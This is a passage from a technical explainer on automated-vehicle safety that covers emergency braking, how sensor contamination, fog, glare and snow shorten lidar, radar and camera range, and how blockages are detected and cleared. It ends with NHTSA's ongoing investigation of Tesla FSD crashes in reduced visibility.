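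The emergency path cannot distinguish a pedestrian from an empty cardboard box, or predict that someone is about to step out of the way. These limits matter less for a shuttle at 20 km/h, because it only has to consider objects a few metres ahead and an unnecessary stop is fairly mild. A car at 110 km/h would have to respond to objects almost 70 m away, where it is much harder to tell whether something is in the car's lane. A needless emergency stop at that speed is also far more dangerous.

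*Corridor-Based Monitoring and Emergency Braking Decision for Automated Vehicle Safety* (Pan, Nenchev and colleagues, 2026) describes a research vehicle with an extra lidar mounted low at the front, connected to a small computer that can apply the brakes. The main software sends this computer the car's planned route. The computer uses the route to judge which objects matter, and ignores everything outside the strip of road that the car's body will pass over.

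The strip has to follow the car's corners closely in a bend. The team tested this in simulation at speeds of up to 30 km/h, with an obstacle at the strip's outer edge. A simpler, parallelogram-shaped monitoring area eventually included every obstacle, but too late to prevent a collision in 36.1% of the trials. With the accurately shaped strip, the car always stopped in time.

Even this emergency path usually waits for two or three consecutive scans from the lidar, which makes ten scans a second. It brakes after a single scan only if a new object is already very close and blocks enough of the route. Pan and colleagues tested the decision rules in 200,000 simulated encounters with a pedestrian-sized target crossing the road. The system braked unnecessarily in 1.12% of the encounters that would not have ended in a collision. It did not brake at all in 24.2% of the collisions that immediate braking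 could have prevented.

The researchers accept this many misses because they expect the main software to handle most crossings, leaving the emergency path for sudden intrusions. Even when the emergency path commands braking, the car may still hit the pedestrian. For targets that had been in view for at least three scans, the command came on average 0.35 s before the expected impact, and the simulated brakes had no effect for the first 0.2 s after the command.

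A vehicle with two braking systems needs a rule for choosing between their commands. Uber's Volvo had no such rule, which was one reason its factory emergency braking was off when it crashed in Tempe. The other reason was that Volvo's and Uber's radars used the same frequencies and could interfere with each other. After the crash, the two companies agreed when each system should have priority, and Uber changed its radar frequencies. Volvo's emergency braking then stayed on during automated driving.

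### From the brake command to the tyres

Sending a brake command takes very little time, about 1 ms on PerceptIn's shuttle. The shuttle's mechanical parts then needed 19 ms to start reacting, and the brakes need more time after that to reach full force. The 19 ms figure is a poor guide to ordinary cars, which are heavier.

In a car with hydraulic brakes, fluid pressure pushes the brake pads against a disc at each wheel. The pads first have to close a small gap, and braking force builds up only after they touch the disc. Fully electric brakes press the pads with motors instead, which avoids the time needed to build up fluid pressure, but the motors still have to close the gap and increase the force.

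In their simulation, Pan and colleagues assume, rather than measure, a delay of 0.2 s without any braking, followed by a gradual rise of 0.15 s towards a deceleration of 7.5 m/s². At 50 km/h, this would add about 4.9 m to the stopping distance. Halving both durations would save about 2.4 m, as much as cutting 175 ms from the software's processing time.

Software can further delay full braking by limiting how quickly braking builds up, which makes the ride smoother. At the time of the Tempe crash, Uber's software let deceleration increase by no more than 5 m/s² each second, so it needed 1.4 s to reach its maximum of 7 m/s². At 50 km/h, this limit alone adds about 9 m to the stopping distance. Uber later raised the limit to 20 m/s² each second, which reduces the extra distance to 2.4 m.

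Both this limit and the one-second pause mattered in Tempe. If the car had started braking as soon as it recognised the emergency, 1.2 s before impact, and the woman had still been in its path, it would have hit her at roughly 35 mph under the original limit and about 23 mph under the later one. The actual impact speed was 39 mph. Both estimates leave out any delay in the brakes.

The tyres' grip on the road limits how fast a car can slow down, however quickly the brakes respond. Police in Tempe calculated that the Volvo could have braked at an average of about 9 m/s² on the dry road. Theodoridis and colleagues use 8 m/s², a common estimate of the maximum for a passenger car on a dry road.

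Less grip leaves a car less time to react before it must brake. A car travelling at 50 km/h that brakes at 9 m/s² can avoid hitting an obstacle 20 m ahead if the total delay before braking is at most 0.67 s. On a slippery road where it can brake at only 5 m/s², the limit falls to 0.05 s. NVIDIA's test car needed about twice that long just to turn camera images into a path, so a car on such a road has to slow down before any hazard appears.

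## How dirt, water and glare shorten the distance a car can see

The stopping distances above assume that the sensors detect an obstacle as soon as nothing blocks the view, but a sensor with a dirty cover may detect it later. The dirt doesn't delay the sensor's frames or slow the computer's processing, so measured latency stays the same. But an object that a clean sensor would detect at 150 m may not show up in the data until it is 80 m away, and the car loses the time it takes to drive those 70 m.

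Engineers call dirt, water, ice, insects and other matter on a sensor's outer surface contamination. Bad weather often causes it, but *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) lists its effects separately from those of fog, rain or dust in the air: matter on the cover creates blind spots or weakens the signal, while airborne particles scatter light and reduce contrast and range. Mud on the cover weakens the echo from every distance by the same factor and stays there when the weather clears, whereas fog removes a further share of the light with every metre it travels. *Weather Classification Using an Automotive LIDAR Sensor* adds that the target itself can be wet, dirty or covered in snow, which changes how much light it reflects.

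### From lost light to lost seconds

A lidar's light crosses the cover twice, once on the way out and once on the way back. If the cover lets through a fraction T each way, the echo has only T² of its full strength. In clear air, the echo from a target large enough to fill the beam also weakens with the square of the distance. The lidar registers a point only if the echo exceeds a minimum strength, so

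maximum range ≈ T × maximum range with a fully transparent cover

Suppose dirt halves the transmission of a lidar that normally reaches 200 m. The echo drops to a quarter of its strength because the light passes through the dirt twice. A target must then be half as far away to be detected, so the range falls to 100 m. A car travelling at 30 m/s (108 km/h) covers the lost 100 m in 3.3 s, which is more time than most software improvements could save.

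Whether the car needs those 3.3 s depends on the road. On a dry road, with a total delay of 0.3 s and braking at 7 m/s², it stops from 30 m/s in 73 m, so a range of 100 m is still enough. On a slippery road, braking at only 5 m/s², it needs 99 m, which leaves a margin of 1 m. If the transmission falls to 0.3, the range is 60 m, which is too short even on the dry road with no delay.

The same dirt does not stop the lidar from detecting a child who steps out from behind a parked car 20 m ahead. A lidar with half its normal transmission still has a range of 100 m, and the echo from 20 m is about 25 times as strong as detection requires. The range drops below 20 m only when transmission falls below a tenth of normal. A thin, even layer of dirt is therefore mainly a problem on fast roads, but a thick patch can hide a pedestrian on any street.

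Dark objects leave less margin because lidar detects them at shorter range. *A Benchmark for Lidar Sensors in Fog* (Bijelic, Gruber and Ritter, 2019) lists an older lidar that detects a target reflecting 80% of the light at up to 120 m, but one reflecting 10% at only 50 m. Halving the transmission would reduce the range for the darker target to 25 m, which is just enough to stop from about 60 km/h on a dry road.

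### Mud, dew and scratches on a lidar

Engineers from Hyundai and the Korea Electronics Technology Institute drove a car with a front-mounted lidar through muddy puddles in Nevada. After one day, almost no light could pass through the lidar's cover. Park, Cho and colleagues then recreated this by spreading mud on the cover of a Valeo lidar and aiming it at a 1.5 m by 1.5 m panel just 5 m away (*An Automotive LiDAR Performance Test Method in Dynamic Driving Conditions*, 2023). The mud reduced the signal intensity by up to 95.1% and the number of points on the panel by up to 99.9%.

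At that level, the lidar can detect almost nothing. The test does not show how much a lighter coat of mud would shorten the range, and Park and colleagues stress that they were studying complete blockage, not suggesting that lidars generally fail on muddy roads. A thinner layer can still shorten the range considerably. *Perception and Sensing for Autonomous Vehicles Under Adverse Weather Conditions*, a 2021 review by Zhang, Carballo and colleagues, cites tests in which a nearly even layer of dust cut a lidar's maximum range by 75%. By the formula above, such a layer lets through a quarter of the light each way.

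How dirty a lidar's cover looks is a poor guide to how much the sensor can still detect. *Contaminations on lidar sensor covers* (2022) compared dew, dirt, foam, water and oil on two lidars. Dew alone left a spinning Ouster lidar almost completely blind, probably because its tiny droplets cover the whole surface and scatter light in all directions. The other lidar has a single beam. Dew, foam and artificial dirt blocked its view completely when they covered the entire transmitter, and they also reflected some of the outgoing light straight back into the sensor.

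The position of the dirt also affects the signal a lidar receives. Son, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Experimental Analysis of Various Blockage Performance for LiDAR Sensor Cleaning Evaluation*, sprayed several kinds of dust and artificial bird droppings onto lidar windows and fired crickets at them with an air gun. When they tried blockages on a working lidar, the received signal varied so much with the position of the blockage that they switched to separate sample covers to compare materials fairly.

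The most detailed recent tests come from the Virginia Tech Transportation Institute, which studied lasting damage and deposits for NHTSA. In *Safety Implications of Potential Advanced Driver Assistance Systems Sensor Degradation*, Stowe, Alcazar and colleagues (2025) mounted lidars, radars and cameras on a moving car behind treated panels. They sandblasted clear acrylic to imitate heavy pitting and scratches, and used silicone sealant to imitate tree sap. The most heavily sandblasted panel reduced the number of points a 128-beam lidar detected on a car 13 m away from 2,050 to 62.

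The number of points on an object normally falls with the square of its distance, so a clean lidar would record about 62 points from the same car at 75 m. The car still appeared in the data at 13 m, but with as little detail as if it were almost six times as far away. An object with few points is harder to recognise, and one near the limit of the lidar's range may appear in one sweep and vanish in the next. Software that waits for several detections in a row then has to restart its count.

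Stowe and colleagues used satellite positioning to find the lidar points that belonged to the other car. Driving software can't locate other cars this way, so the tests probably understate how hard the car would be to detect. The sealant did less harm than the sandblasting. On a solid-state lidar, the thickest layer of sealant reduced the number of points from 666 to 425.

### Raindrops on the cover

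A raindrop is almost perfectly transparent, but its curved surface bends light like a small lens. In a simulation in *Investigation of Automotive LiDAR Vision in Rain from Material and Optical Perspectives* (Pao, Howorth and colleagues, 2024), 91% of a laser beam's power passed through a dry plastic cover to a detector on the other side. A 1 mm drop in the beam's path cut this to 10% by sending most of the light in other directions. If the echo had to return through the same drop, a lidar with a 200 m range would reach only about 22 m in that direction. Drops therefore tend to shorten the range only in the directions they cover, while an even layer of dust shortens it in every direction.

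The shape of the drops depends on the cover's coating. Pao and colleagues placed single drops on four coatings, ranging from one that water spreads across to an extremely water-repellent one, and pointed a lidar through them at a surface 2.25 m away. The extremely water-repellent coating did best because drops usually bounce off it within 20 ms. The coating that water spreads across came second because flatter drops bend the light less.

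Ordinary water-repellent coatings, which many manufacturers sell to keep surfaces clear, did worst. Water forms nearly hemispherical beads on them, and the steep sides deflect the beam or trap it inside the drop. Small beads are also too light to slide off quickly. However, the ranking comes from tests of single drops on a stationary cover, and wind at motorway speed may clear the beads. Pao and colleagues note that the coating that spreads water keeps the view clear only in lighter rain. In heavy rain or at high speed, the water forms a film, which scatters the beams in all directions if it ripples.

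### Fog, snow and dust in the air

Fog weakens a lidar's light on the way out and again on the way back, so its effect builds up with distance. If ξ is the share of the light that the fog removes per metre over a very short path, the maximum range for a large target follows from

range × e^(ξ × range) = T × clear-air range

Meteorologists commonly define visibility as the distance over which fog removes 95% of a beam, which makes the extinction coefficient ξ about 3 divided by the visibility. With a visibility of 40 m, a lidar that reaches 120 m in clear air reaches only 22 m. Doubling the laser's power would add 3 m. A cover that halves the transmission would shorten the range by about 5 m in this fog, compared with 60 m in clear air.

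The fog-chamber measurements agree well with this estimate. Bijelic and colleagues took a target that reflected 90% of light and moved it away from four lidars until its last point disappeared. When visibility was below 40 m, the last point disappeared at well under 25 m. The lidars are now old, but newer ones face the same exponential loss, and eye-safety limits on laser power prevent them from overcoming it simply by using a brighter beam.

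A lidar's range depends partly on its wavelength. Lasers at 1,550 nm are safer for the retina than the common 905 nm ones and can be more powerful, which extends the range to as much as 300 m, according to Matos, Bernardino and colleagues (2024) in *A Survey on Sensor Failures in Autonomous Vehicles*. But *A Methodology to Model the Rain and Fog Effect* cites calculations in which rain and fog affected 905 nm lidars less than lidars at about 1,500 nm, so the longer wavelength loses part of its advantage in rain and fog, when extra range is most useful.

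Fog also surrounds the lidar with a cloud of false points, because droplets close to the car reflect enough light to be detected. Many lidars can report either the strongest echo of each pulse or the last one, and in the chamber tests the last echo matched the clear-weather scene better in fog. *Autoware in Construction* (2026) reports the same for dust on building sites, where the strongest echoes came mainly from the dust cloud, while the last ones showed the ground and other surfaces behind it.

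The Autoware team also filtered dust out of the lidar data by deleting weak echoes from anything above the ground. This reduced false detections, but dark or distant objects return weak echoes too. A dirty cover would weaken every echo and push more real objects below the filter's threshold, so a filter tuned for a clean lidar could make a dirty one detect hazards even later.

Falling rain does less harm than fog over short distances. Zhang and colleagues put the signal loss at about 35 decibels per kilometre for a 905 nm lidar when visibility is under 500 m, and about 10 decibels per kilometre for a 77 GHz radar in heavy rain. At those rates, the echo from an object 50 m away would keep about 45% of its clear-air strength for the lidar and about 80% for the radar. At 200 m, it would keep about 4% and 40%.

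Snowflakes can block the view and reflect light as if they were obstacles. TechWorks' *The Effect of Snow on LiDAR Performance* found that in 30 seconds of lidar data from heavy snowfall in February 2024, the recorded points were closer to the sensor on average than in clear weather at the same place. Snow whirled up by traffic also leaves gaps in the lidar data in front of and behind a car.

Even so, *Beyond the Snowflakes* (2026), an analysis of two winter driving datasets, found that software sometimes detected objects better in heavier snowfall. The complexity of the objects affected the results more than the weather did. Snow is unlikely to help a lidar. More likely, recordings made in different weather also contain different traffic, so comparing their average scores is a poor way to estimate how much later a lidar would detect the same car in snow.

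*AVD* (2026) has a similar weakness, because its targets and distances differed between conditions. Its lidar, mounted on a remotely operated wheelchair, kept 95.9% of its usual share of valid returns in mist and 92.6% in dust, but 76.6% with the aperture partly covered. One would expect that ranking at short distances.

### Dirt and water on a camera

A camera focuses on the road, so a speck of dirt on its lens is far out of focus. Light from each point in the scene reaches the full width of the lens opening, and the speck blocks part of that light for many points at once. If the opening is 2 mm wide and a 1 mm speck sits 10 mm in front of it, the speck can cover at most a quarter of the opening. It therefore dims a soft-edged patch about 17 degrees across without hiding anything completely.

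A 4 mm splash of mud in the same place blacks out the middle 11 degrees of the picture and dims it out to about 33 degrees. At 20 m, the black area is 4 m wide, more than enough to hide a pedestrian. If the splash is on a windscreen 50 mm in front of the opening, the black area shrinks to 0.8 m, which can still hide someone.

A drop of water on the lens bends light from one part of the scene onto pixels that should record another, leaving a smeared patch with little contrast. Zhang and colleagues note that one drop can make a camera useless, however high its resolution. Snow that melts on the lens can refreeze into an opaque layer. Software can partly compensate for rain, but *A Cost-Effective and Climate-Resilient Air Pressure System for Rain Effect Reduction* (2026) notes that its help is limited once the sensor itself is physically impaired.

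Stowe and colleagues tested a common car camera with built-in detection software behind treated panels. Most of the treatments barely changed how far away the camera could detect a car ahead. But with clear shellac, the camera never identified the car in three of the four driving tests, whether the panel had three, six or twelve coats. A thin layer of sealant also clearly shortened the detection distance in one of the faster tests.

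The distortion a coating causes seems to matter more than its thickness. When Stowe and colleagues put shellac-coated panels in front of a production car's camera, its lane-keeping software made fewer mistakes with twelve coats than with three or six. They suspect the extra mistakes came from air bubbles, which were more common in the thinner layers.

Several datasets let researchers test detection software on soiled images without dirtying a lens. *Occluded nuScenes* (2025) adds artificial dirt, water blur, soiling patterns and scratches to a public driving dataset, with three levels of severity for the dirt and the water blur. *DRIVE-C* (2026) contains 60 degraded copies of each of ten short driving scenes, covering 12 kinds of damage at five levels. Each copy shows the same traffic as the original, so any drop in accuracy must come from the damage. This avoids the problem with the snow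 recordings.

Researchers could also use such pairs of clean and dirty clips to measure the delay directly. If software first detects a cyclist in frame 40 of the clean clip and frame 70 of the dirty one, at 30 frames a second, the dirt has delayed detection by one second. An accuracy score averaged over all frames would not show this delay.

The value of artificial dirt depends on how well it imitates real dirt. *Occluded nuScenes* places patches at random within a grid, whereas real mud collects where spray and airflow carry it. Photographs of real dirt can be flawed too. In *Soiling detection for Advanced Driver Assistance Systems*, Beránek, Diviš and Gruber (2025) found that WoodScape, a widely used set of images from soiled car cameras, has imprecise labels and overlap between its training and test data. The overlap inflates scores because software can do well on images that closely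 resemble those it was trained on. The labels mark where the dirt is, so a high score on them does not mean that the software can still find a pedestrian behind it.

Matos and colleagues describe a study in which adding camera faults to a driving simulator caused the simulated cars to crash, even with some countermeasures in place.

### Glare

A camera pixel can collect only a limited amount of light during an exposure. Once it is full, extra light makes no difference, so a low sun and the pale road around it appear as the same white. Software cannot recover a pedestrian in that area because the pixels recorded no difference between the pedestrian and the background.

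Glare also affects parts of the image away from the sun, because scratches, dust and the lens surfaces scatter some sunlight across the whole image. This adds roughly the same brightness to dark and light objects, which reduces the contrast between them. If the road has a brightness of 100 and a pedestrian in front of it has a brightness of 60, the difference is 40%. If scattered light adds 300 to both, the values become 400 and 360, and the difference shrinks to 10%. A film of dust that barely affects the image under a cloudy sky can therefore hide a pedestrian when the sun is low.

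Sunlight affects lidars less because they detect brief pulses of their own wavelength, but it also contains that wavelength and adds noise. Park and colleagues shone artificial sunlight of 80,000 lux at their lidar, matching the strongest they had measured in the Nevada desert. The average signal intensity fell by 47%, but the number of points on a nearby target by only 1.6%.

The target was so close that even the weakened echoes were strong enough to register. Echoes from distant objects are closer to the detection limit, and on the road the same lidar recorded more points from a car 10 to 50 m ahead at night than by day. The 1.6% figure is therefore not evidence that the lidar keeps its maximum range in bright sun.

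### Water, snow and ice in front of a radar

A 77 GHz radar's wavelength is about 4,000 times that of a 905 nm lidar, so its waves pass through fog and fine dust almost undisturbed. Glare does not affect it either. Its weak point is liquid water, which absorbs radio waves strongly at this frequency. A film of water a tenth of a millimetre thick absorbs roughly half the signal's power each time the signal passes through, and the film's surface reflects some more.

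A film on the sensor shortens a radar's range less than a lidar's. A radar's beam is much wider than most objects, so the outgoing wave and the echo both spread out, and the echo weakens with the fourth power of the distance. The maximum range therefore falls with the square root of the film's transmission. A film that halves the transmission cuts a 200 m range to 141 m, so a car at 30 m/s loses about 2 s of warning, compared with 3.3 s for a lidar.

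Wet snow weakens the beam more than dry snow does because it contains liquid water and forms larger flakes. Zhang and colleagues estimate a loss of about 6 decibels per kilometre in very heavy snowfall, which is modest over the distances a car needs. Snow that sticks to the sensor's cover can do more harm. Ice and snow absorb little of the beam when dry, but an uneven crust can bend it, and as the crust melts it leaves a film of water.

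Many radars sit behind a bumper, where a driver cannot see dirt build up. Stowe and colleagues imitated road grime and poor repairs with asphalt sealer, body filler over metal mesh, and epoxy containing steel. They placed these in front of the radars of three production cars and drove towards a stationary dummy car at 25 mph. One car neither warned nor braked when its radar was behind even the thinnest layer of steel-filled epoxy, or a medium or thick layer of asphalt sealer. The other two braked every time.

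All three cars also had a camera, which the researchers left uncovered. The two successful cars may have relied more on the camera, or processed weak radar echoes differently. In separate tests of the radars alone, the coatings changed echo strength more than they changed the measured position. Stowe and colleagues warn that the change in strength could delay detection.

### Condition by condition

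Zhang and colleagues rate how badly each condition affects each sensor. On their scale, 0 means a negligible effect, 3 means errors up to 30% of the time, 4 means errors 30 to 50% of the time, and 5 means false detections or outright failure.

| Condition | Lidar | Radar | Camera |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light rain | 2 | 0 | 3 |
| Heavy rain | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| Fog, visibility under 500 m | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| Dense smoke or mist, visibility under 100 m | 5 | 2 | 5 |
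| Snow | 5 | 2 | 2 to 3 |
| Strong light | 2 | 0 | 5 |
| Contamination | 3 | 2 | 5 |

The ratings summarize other people's tests and are not measurements themselves, and a single number for contamination covers everything from thin dust to thick mud. The lidar's 3 looks too mild for dew or mud, which can blind it completely. The cameras' low ratings for falling snow also don't account for flakes sticking to the lens.

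Radar has the best rating in every row except snow, where the camera's rating is about the same. However, it cannot replace the other sensors, because it records far less detail and often cannot reliably distinguish a pedestrian from other objects. This matters most in fog, which weakens both the lidar and the camera, so the car must rely largely on radar to detect hazards.

A car can make up for a shorter view by driving more slowly. If dust cuts its lidar range from 200 m to 50 m and no other sensor covers the lost distance, it has to slow to about 88 km/h to stop within 50 m on a dry road, or to about 75 km/h if it can brake at only 5 m/s². Its software has to detect the drop in range before it can choose the right speed.

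## Noticing and clearing a blocked sensor

Degradation detection software recognises when a sensor's view is failing. This is difficult because an object detector returns the same empty list for a clear road as for a camera blinded by the sun. The software has to use other clues in the data to tell whether the road is empty or the sensor is blocked.

### Clues in camera images

As a car moves, the scene shifts across the camera's image, but dirt on the lens stays on the same pixels. Software can compare successive frames and mark any patch that hardly changes. This needs a second or two of driving and doesn't work while the car is stopped. The software can also wrongly mark a clear sky or the car's own bonnet as dirt.

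An image classifier, a type of neural network, can check a single frame for blockage, even when the car is standing still. It divides the picture into tiles and labels each one as, for example, clean, partly transparent or opaque. Mud close to the lens is out of focus, and its soft edges help the network tell it from an object on the road. A thin film is harder to recognise because it looks much like mist or a plain grey wall. The network also depends on its training photographs and their labels, and Beránek and colleagues found imprecise labels in WoodScape, a widely used set.

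The simplest check for glare is to count the pixels that have reached their maximum value. This takes almost no computing time, but a white lorry in full sun can also saturate thousands of pixels. The check can also miss scattered sunlight, which lowers contrast across the whole image but may saturate very few pixels.

### Clues in lidar and radar data

A lidar gets no echo from the open sky, so missing points don't prove that its cover is dirty. The road is a better test, because a beam that leaves a lidar 1.8 m above the ground and points 5 degrees downwards should hit the road about 21 m away. If a whole group of such beams returns nothing, or returns echoes from only a few centimetres away, something is probably covering the sensor. A wet road can leave a similar gap, because it reflects much of the light away from the car like a mirror.

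Counting lidar echoes from the road reveals thick mud on the sensor but may miss a thin layer of dust. A lidar that has lost half its range can still detect the road at 21 m, so the number of nearby echoes barely changes. The software also has to measure the strength of the echoes and average it over a long stretch of road, since fresh asphalt reflects less light than pale concrete.

In *AVD*, a wheelchair-mounted lidar kept 76.6% of its usual valid returns when its aperture was partly covered and 92.6% in dust. An alarm set to trigger below 85% would have detected the partial cover but not the dust.

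Fog and dirt can both produce false points close to the car. Points from fog flicker from one sweep to the next, whereas dirt on a fixed cover affects the same directions every time. The difference matters because washing the cover removes dirt but doesn't help in fog.

The car can also check its sensors against each other. Suppose the radar tracks a vehicle 80 m ahead but the camera detects nothing there. The radar may have picked up a reflection from a sign, or the camera may be blinded. If a healthy camera misses 5% of the vehicles that the radar tracks, and the misses are independent, it will miss four in a row once in 160,000 times. Four misses in a row are therefore strong evidence that the camera is blocked, although a single patch of fog could cause all four.

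This comparison needs other traffic. On an empty road, the car can instead compare what its sensors detect with a detailed map, if the map contains fixed objects such as signs and buildings. If the map puts a large sign 100 m ahead and the lidar first detects it at 50 m, the lidar has probably lost range. Waymo says its maps help in poor visibility, but doesn't say whether it uses them to measure sensor range.

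### False alarms and missed impairments

Suppose a car's software detects 95% of camera impairments and gives a false alarm in 1% of clear minutes. If the camera is impaired for one minute in every thousand, 100,000 minutes of driving contain 100 impaired minutes. The software detects 95 of them but also raises 999 false alarms, so more than nine in ten alarms are false. That is a false alarm about every 100 minutes. A driver who gets false warnings that often will soon stop taking them seriously, and a driverless car would slow down for no reason at the same rate.

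Engineers can require stronger evidence before the software raises an alarm. If this cuts false alarms to 0.1% of clear minutes, or about 100, but lowers the detection rate to 70%, the software misses 30 of the 100 impaired minutes.

Waiting for the evidence to persist also delays the reaction. If the software checks the view once a second and needs three matching results, it can take up to 3 s to react. A car at 30 m/s (108 km/h) travels 90 m in that time, which may be farther than its sensors can reach.

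Carmakers publish little about how often their detectors are wrong. In July 2026, NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator, asked Tesla for the numbers of correct alarms, false alarms, misses and correct all-clears for two programs, Legacy Vision Failsafe and Vision Failsafe Ranker (*Information Request ID EA26002-01*). NHTSA also asked whether efforts to reduce false alarms and unnecessary braking made the software miss more real impairments.

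### Washing, wiping and heating

Most cleaning systems spray washer fluid and then blow away what is left with air. Son and colleagues tested this on a sample lidar cover with a fairly weak wash (one second of fluid at 0.5 bar and one second of air at 2 bar). They photographed the cover before and after, and measured the area the wash had cleared.

While the dirt was still wet, the wash cleared at least 94.5% of the area for all five dusts when the mixture contained 10 or 30% dust. At 50%, standard test dusts from Arizona and Japan still came off well, but the wash was much less effective on a Korean dust and removed almost none of the kaolin, a fine white clay. The kaolin mixture was about six times as thick as the Korean one and 60 times as thick as the Arizona one.

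Drying made most of the dirt harder to remove, though three of the dusts at the lowest concentration still washed off almost completely. Five minutes under a heater cut the area cleared of artificial bird droppings by about 62 percentage points. A second wash helped considerably with several of the stubborn mixtures, so the cleaning system needs a way to check its result and wash again.

Each wash took two seconds, during which a car at 50 km/h travels 28 m and one at 30 m/s travels 60 m. Fluid running across the cover can disturb the sensor's view during the wash. A car with several sensors therefore does better to wash them one at a time, so that a neighbouring sensor can cover at least part of the same area.

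How much of the lidar's range returns depends on the pattern of the remaining dirt as well as the area cleared. If the remaining 5.5% of the dirt is scattered in fine specks, the range formula gives a recovered range of about 189 m for a 200 m lidar. If it forms a vertical streak on the cover of a lidar that scans 120 degrees, it could block a strip 6.6 degrees wide. At 20 m, that strip is 2.3 m across, which is wide enough to hide a pedestrian.

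According to Son and colleagues, wipers remove dirt best because they touch it directly. But they add cost, wear out and change the car's appearance. A wiper also passes in front of the sensor on each stroke, and if it drags grit across a plastic cover, it can leave scratches that washing can't remove.

Some systems remove water electrically. One type vibrates the cover to shake drops off, and another applies a voltage that changes the drops' shape so they run off more easily. Neither needs pumps or nozzles, but Son and colleagues warn that damage to the outer wiring could shorten the systems' life. Coatings work continuously without power, but the ordinary water-repellent kind did worst in Pao and colleagues' tests.

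Heating is the usual way to clear ice and dew from a sensor cover, but it is slow. A 1 mm layer of ice on a 100 cm² cover weighs about 9 g. Warming it from −10 °C and melting it takes roughly 3,300 joules, or just over a minute with a 50-watt heater, even if no heat escapes. A car at 50 km/h travels about 900 m in that time, so it makes more sense to switch the heater on before ice forms. Early heating also prevents dew, which cannot settle on a cover slightly warmer than the surrounding air.

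None of these methods removes fog, airborne dust or low sun. NHTSA makes the same distinction in its request to Tesla. The request covers conditions that the vehicle cannot clear, but not ordinary rain or darkness that wipers and headlights can deal with.

### Driving with a reduced view

A car that cannot restore its view has to slow down, which takes time. If a car is travelling at 30 m/s (108 km/h) when dust cuts its view to 50 m, its safe speed on a dry road falls to 88 km/h. Braking gently at 3 m/s², the car needs 1.9 s to reach that speed and travels 51 m on the way. Until then, it could not stop in time for a stationary object that appeared at the edge of its view.

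Harder braking stops the car in a shorter distance but increases the risk of being hit from behind, especially in fog, where the following driver cannot see far either. Slowing down early on weak evidence of a blocked sensor is probably safer than waiting for strong evidence and braking hard. This favors a gentle response that the software can trigger often and cancel easily.

The car can also rely on its other sensors. The software then has to stop using the impaired one, because bad data can do more harm than none, as the late camera images did at Zoox. But sensors are only partly interchangeable. A car whose front camera is blocked can follow the vehicle ahead using radar and lidar, but neither can detect whether a traffic light is red.

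If the remaining sensors are not good enough, a driverless car has to stop. From 30 m/s, full braking at 7 m/s² takes 4.3 s and 64 m, while a gentle stop at 2 m/s² takes 15 s and 225 m. Stopping in a motorway lane risks a rear-end collision, so the car should head for the hard shoulder. It needs some view of the road beside it to do that, so it has to start the manoeuvre before it loses its last usable sensor.

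Cars with a human supervisor can hand control to the driver. Son and colleagues point out that such cars can warn the driver to deal with the dirt, whereas fully automated ones must clean their own sensors while driving. For a warning to be useful, the software must recognise the problem early enough for the driver to look up, understand the situation and act.

### The investigation of Tesla

Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, steers, accelerates and brakes by itself, but the driver must watch the road and take over when necessary. FSD relies only on cameras. Tesla began dropping radar in mid-2021 and, as part of that change, added a degradation detection system through a software update.

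On 17 October 2024, NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation, PE24031, after four crashes in which a Tesla using FSD entered an area of poor visibility. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2024) gives sun glare, fog and airborne dust as examples of such conditions. In one crash, the car hit and killed a pedestrian.

By 18 March 2026, the count had reached nine crashes, with one person killed and another injured. NHTSA upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, EA26002, which covers an estimated 3.2 million vehicles. Its *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) explains why. In the crashes that investigators had reviewed, the system did not detect common conditions that impaired the cameras, or gave no alert "until immediately before the crash occurred". Tesla's responses revealed further crashes in similar conditions, and in each one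 FSD lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

The agency does not say how many seconds "immediately before" means. Given typical human reaction times, an alert half a second before impact would come too late for most drivers even to touch the brake.

The fatal crash happened on 28 November 2023. Tesla filed its report on 27 June 2024 and began developing an update to the degradation detection system the next day. Tesla's analysis found that the update, had it been installed at the time, "may have affected" three of the nine crashes. The update might not have prevented those three, and the analysis suggests it would have made no difference to the other six.

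The nine crashes cannot show the software's error rate, because the sample excludes drives in which the software recognised glare in time and the driver took over. NHTSA also believes crashes could have been under-reported, because Tesla told investigators that limitations in its data and labelling prevented it from identifying crashes consistently. The agency is examining six more incidents.

On 2 July 2026, NHTSA sent Tesla a 24-part request. In one part, the agency asks Tesla to break the response to poor visibility into separate intervals for every type and severity of condition that makes FSD hand over control.

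| Clock starts when | Clock stops when |
|---|---|
| the obstruction first comes into view | the system recognises it |
| the system recognises it | the system decides to stay on or disengage |
| the system first detects it | the driver gets an alert |
| the driver gets an alert | the system disengages |

These figures would show which step causes most of the delay. If recognition takes 3 s and the alert follows within 0.1 s, Tesla would gain most by improving its detector. If recognition is quick but the system holds back the alert until it is more certain, lowering the alert threshold would help more. For each crash, NHTSA also wants the time between the last visibility alert and the impact.

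The kind of alert matters as well as its timing. In 2024, Tesla changed its "FSD Degraded" warning from red to yellow and removed the chime. A driver looking out of the side window can miss a silent yellow message. NHTSA has asked Tesla for its reasons and for any tests of how the change affected drivers' ability to respond.

Investigators are also asking whether Tesla's public statements give drivers a false idea of the system's limits. Elon Musk wrote that FSD "can operate in all conditions" in reply to a post about its difficulties in fog, rain and direct sunlight. Tesla advertises on its website that the system "Drives for You" and states in a smaller footnote that the driver must supervise it. Drivers who believe the slogan may be slower to take over when the cameras fail.

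Tesla's answers were due on 12 August 2026. NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) moved the deadline for eight of them to 23 September, including those on individual crashes and on the design of the alerts. The deadline for the timing figures did not change.

As of early December 2026, the investigation still appears to be open, and NHTSA does not seem to have published Tesla's answers or announced a recall. According to Electrek's *Tesla is one step away from having to recall FSD*, an engineering analysis typically takes up to 18 months and is the last step before the agency closes a case or seeks a recall. On that schedule, this one would end by about September 2027.

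The timing figures may never become public. Tesla requested confidential treatment for an entire earlier response, and NHTSA's *Notice of Confidential Response to Follow Up Email of 7/1/2025* (2025) confirms that the response has no public version.

### Three kinds of sensor or cameras alone

Waymo argues that a car needs cameras, lidar and radar together because each supplies something the others lack. If one kind fails, the others still provide some information, and disagreement between them can reveal the failure.

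Waymo's main evidence is more than 200 million miles driven without a human driver, which shows that a car with three kinds of sensor can work at scale. Waymo's account doesn't compare its system with a camera-only version, so the record doesn't establish that cameras alone would fail. Detailed maps and a separate layer that checks every planned path may also account for part of the record.

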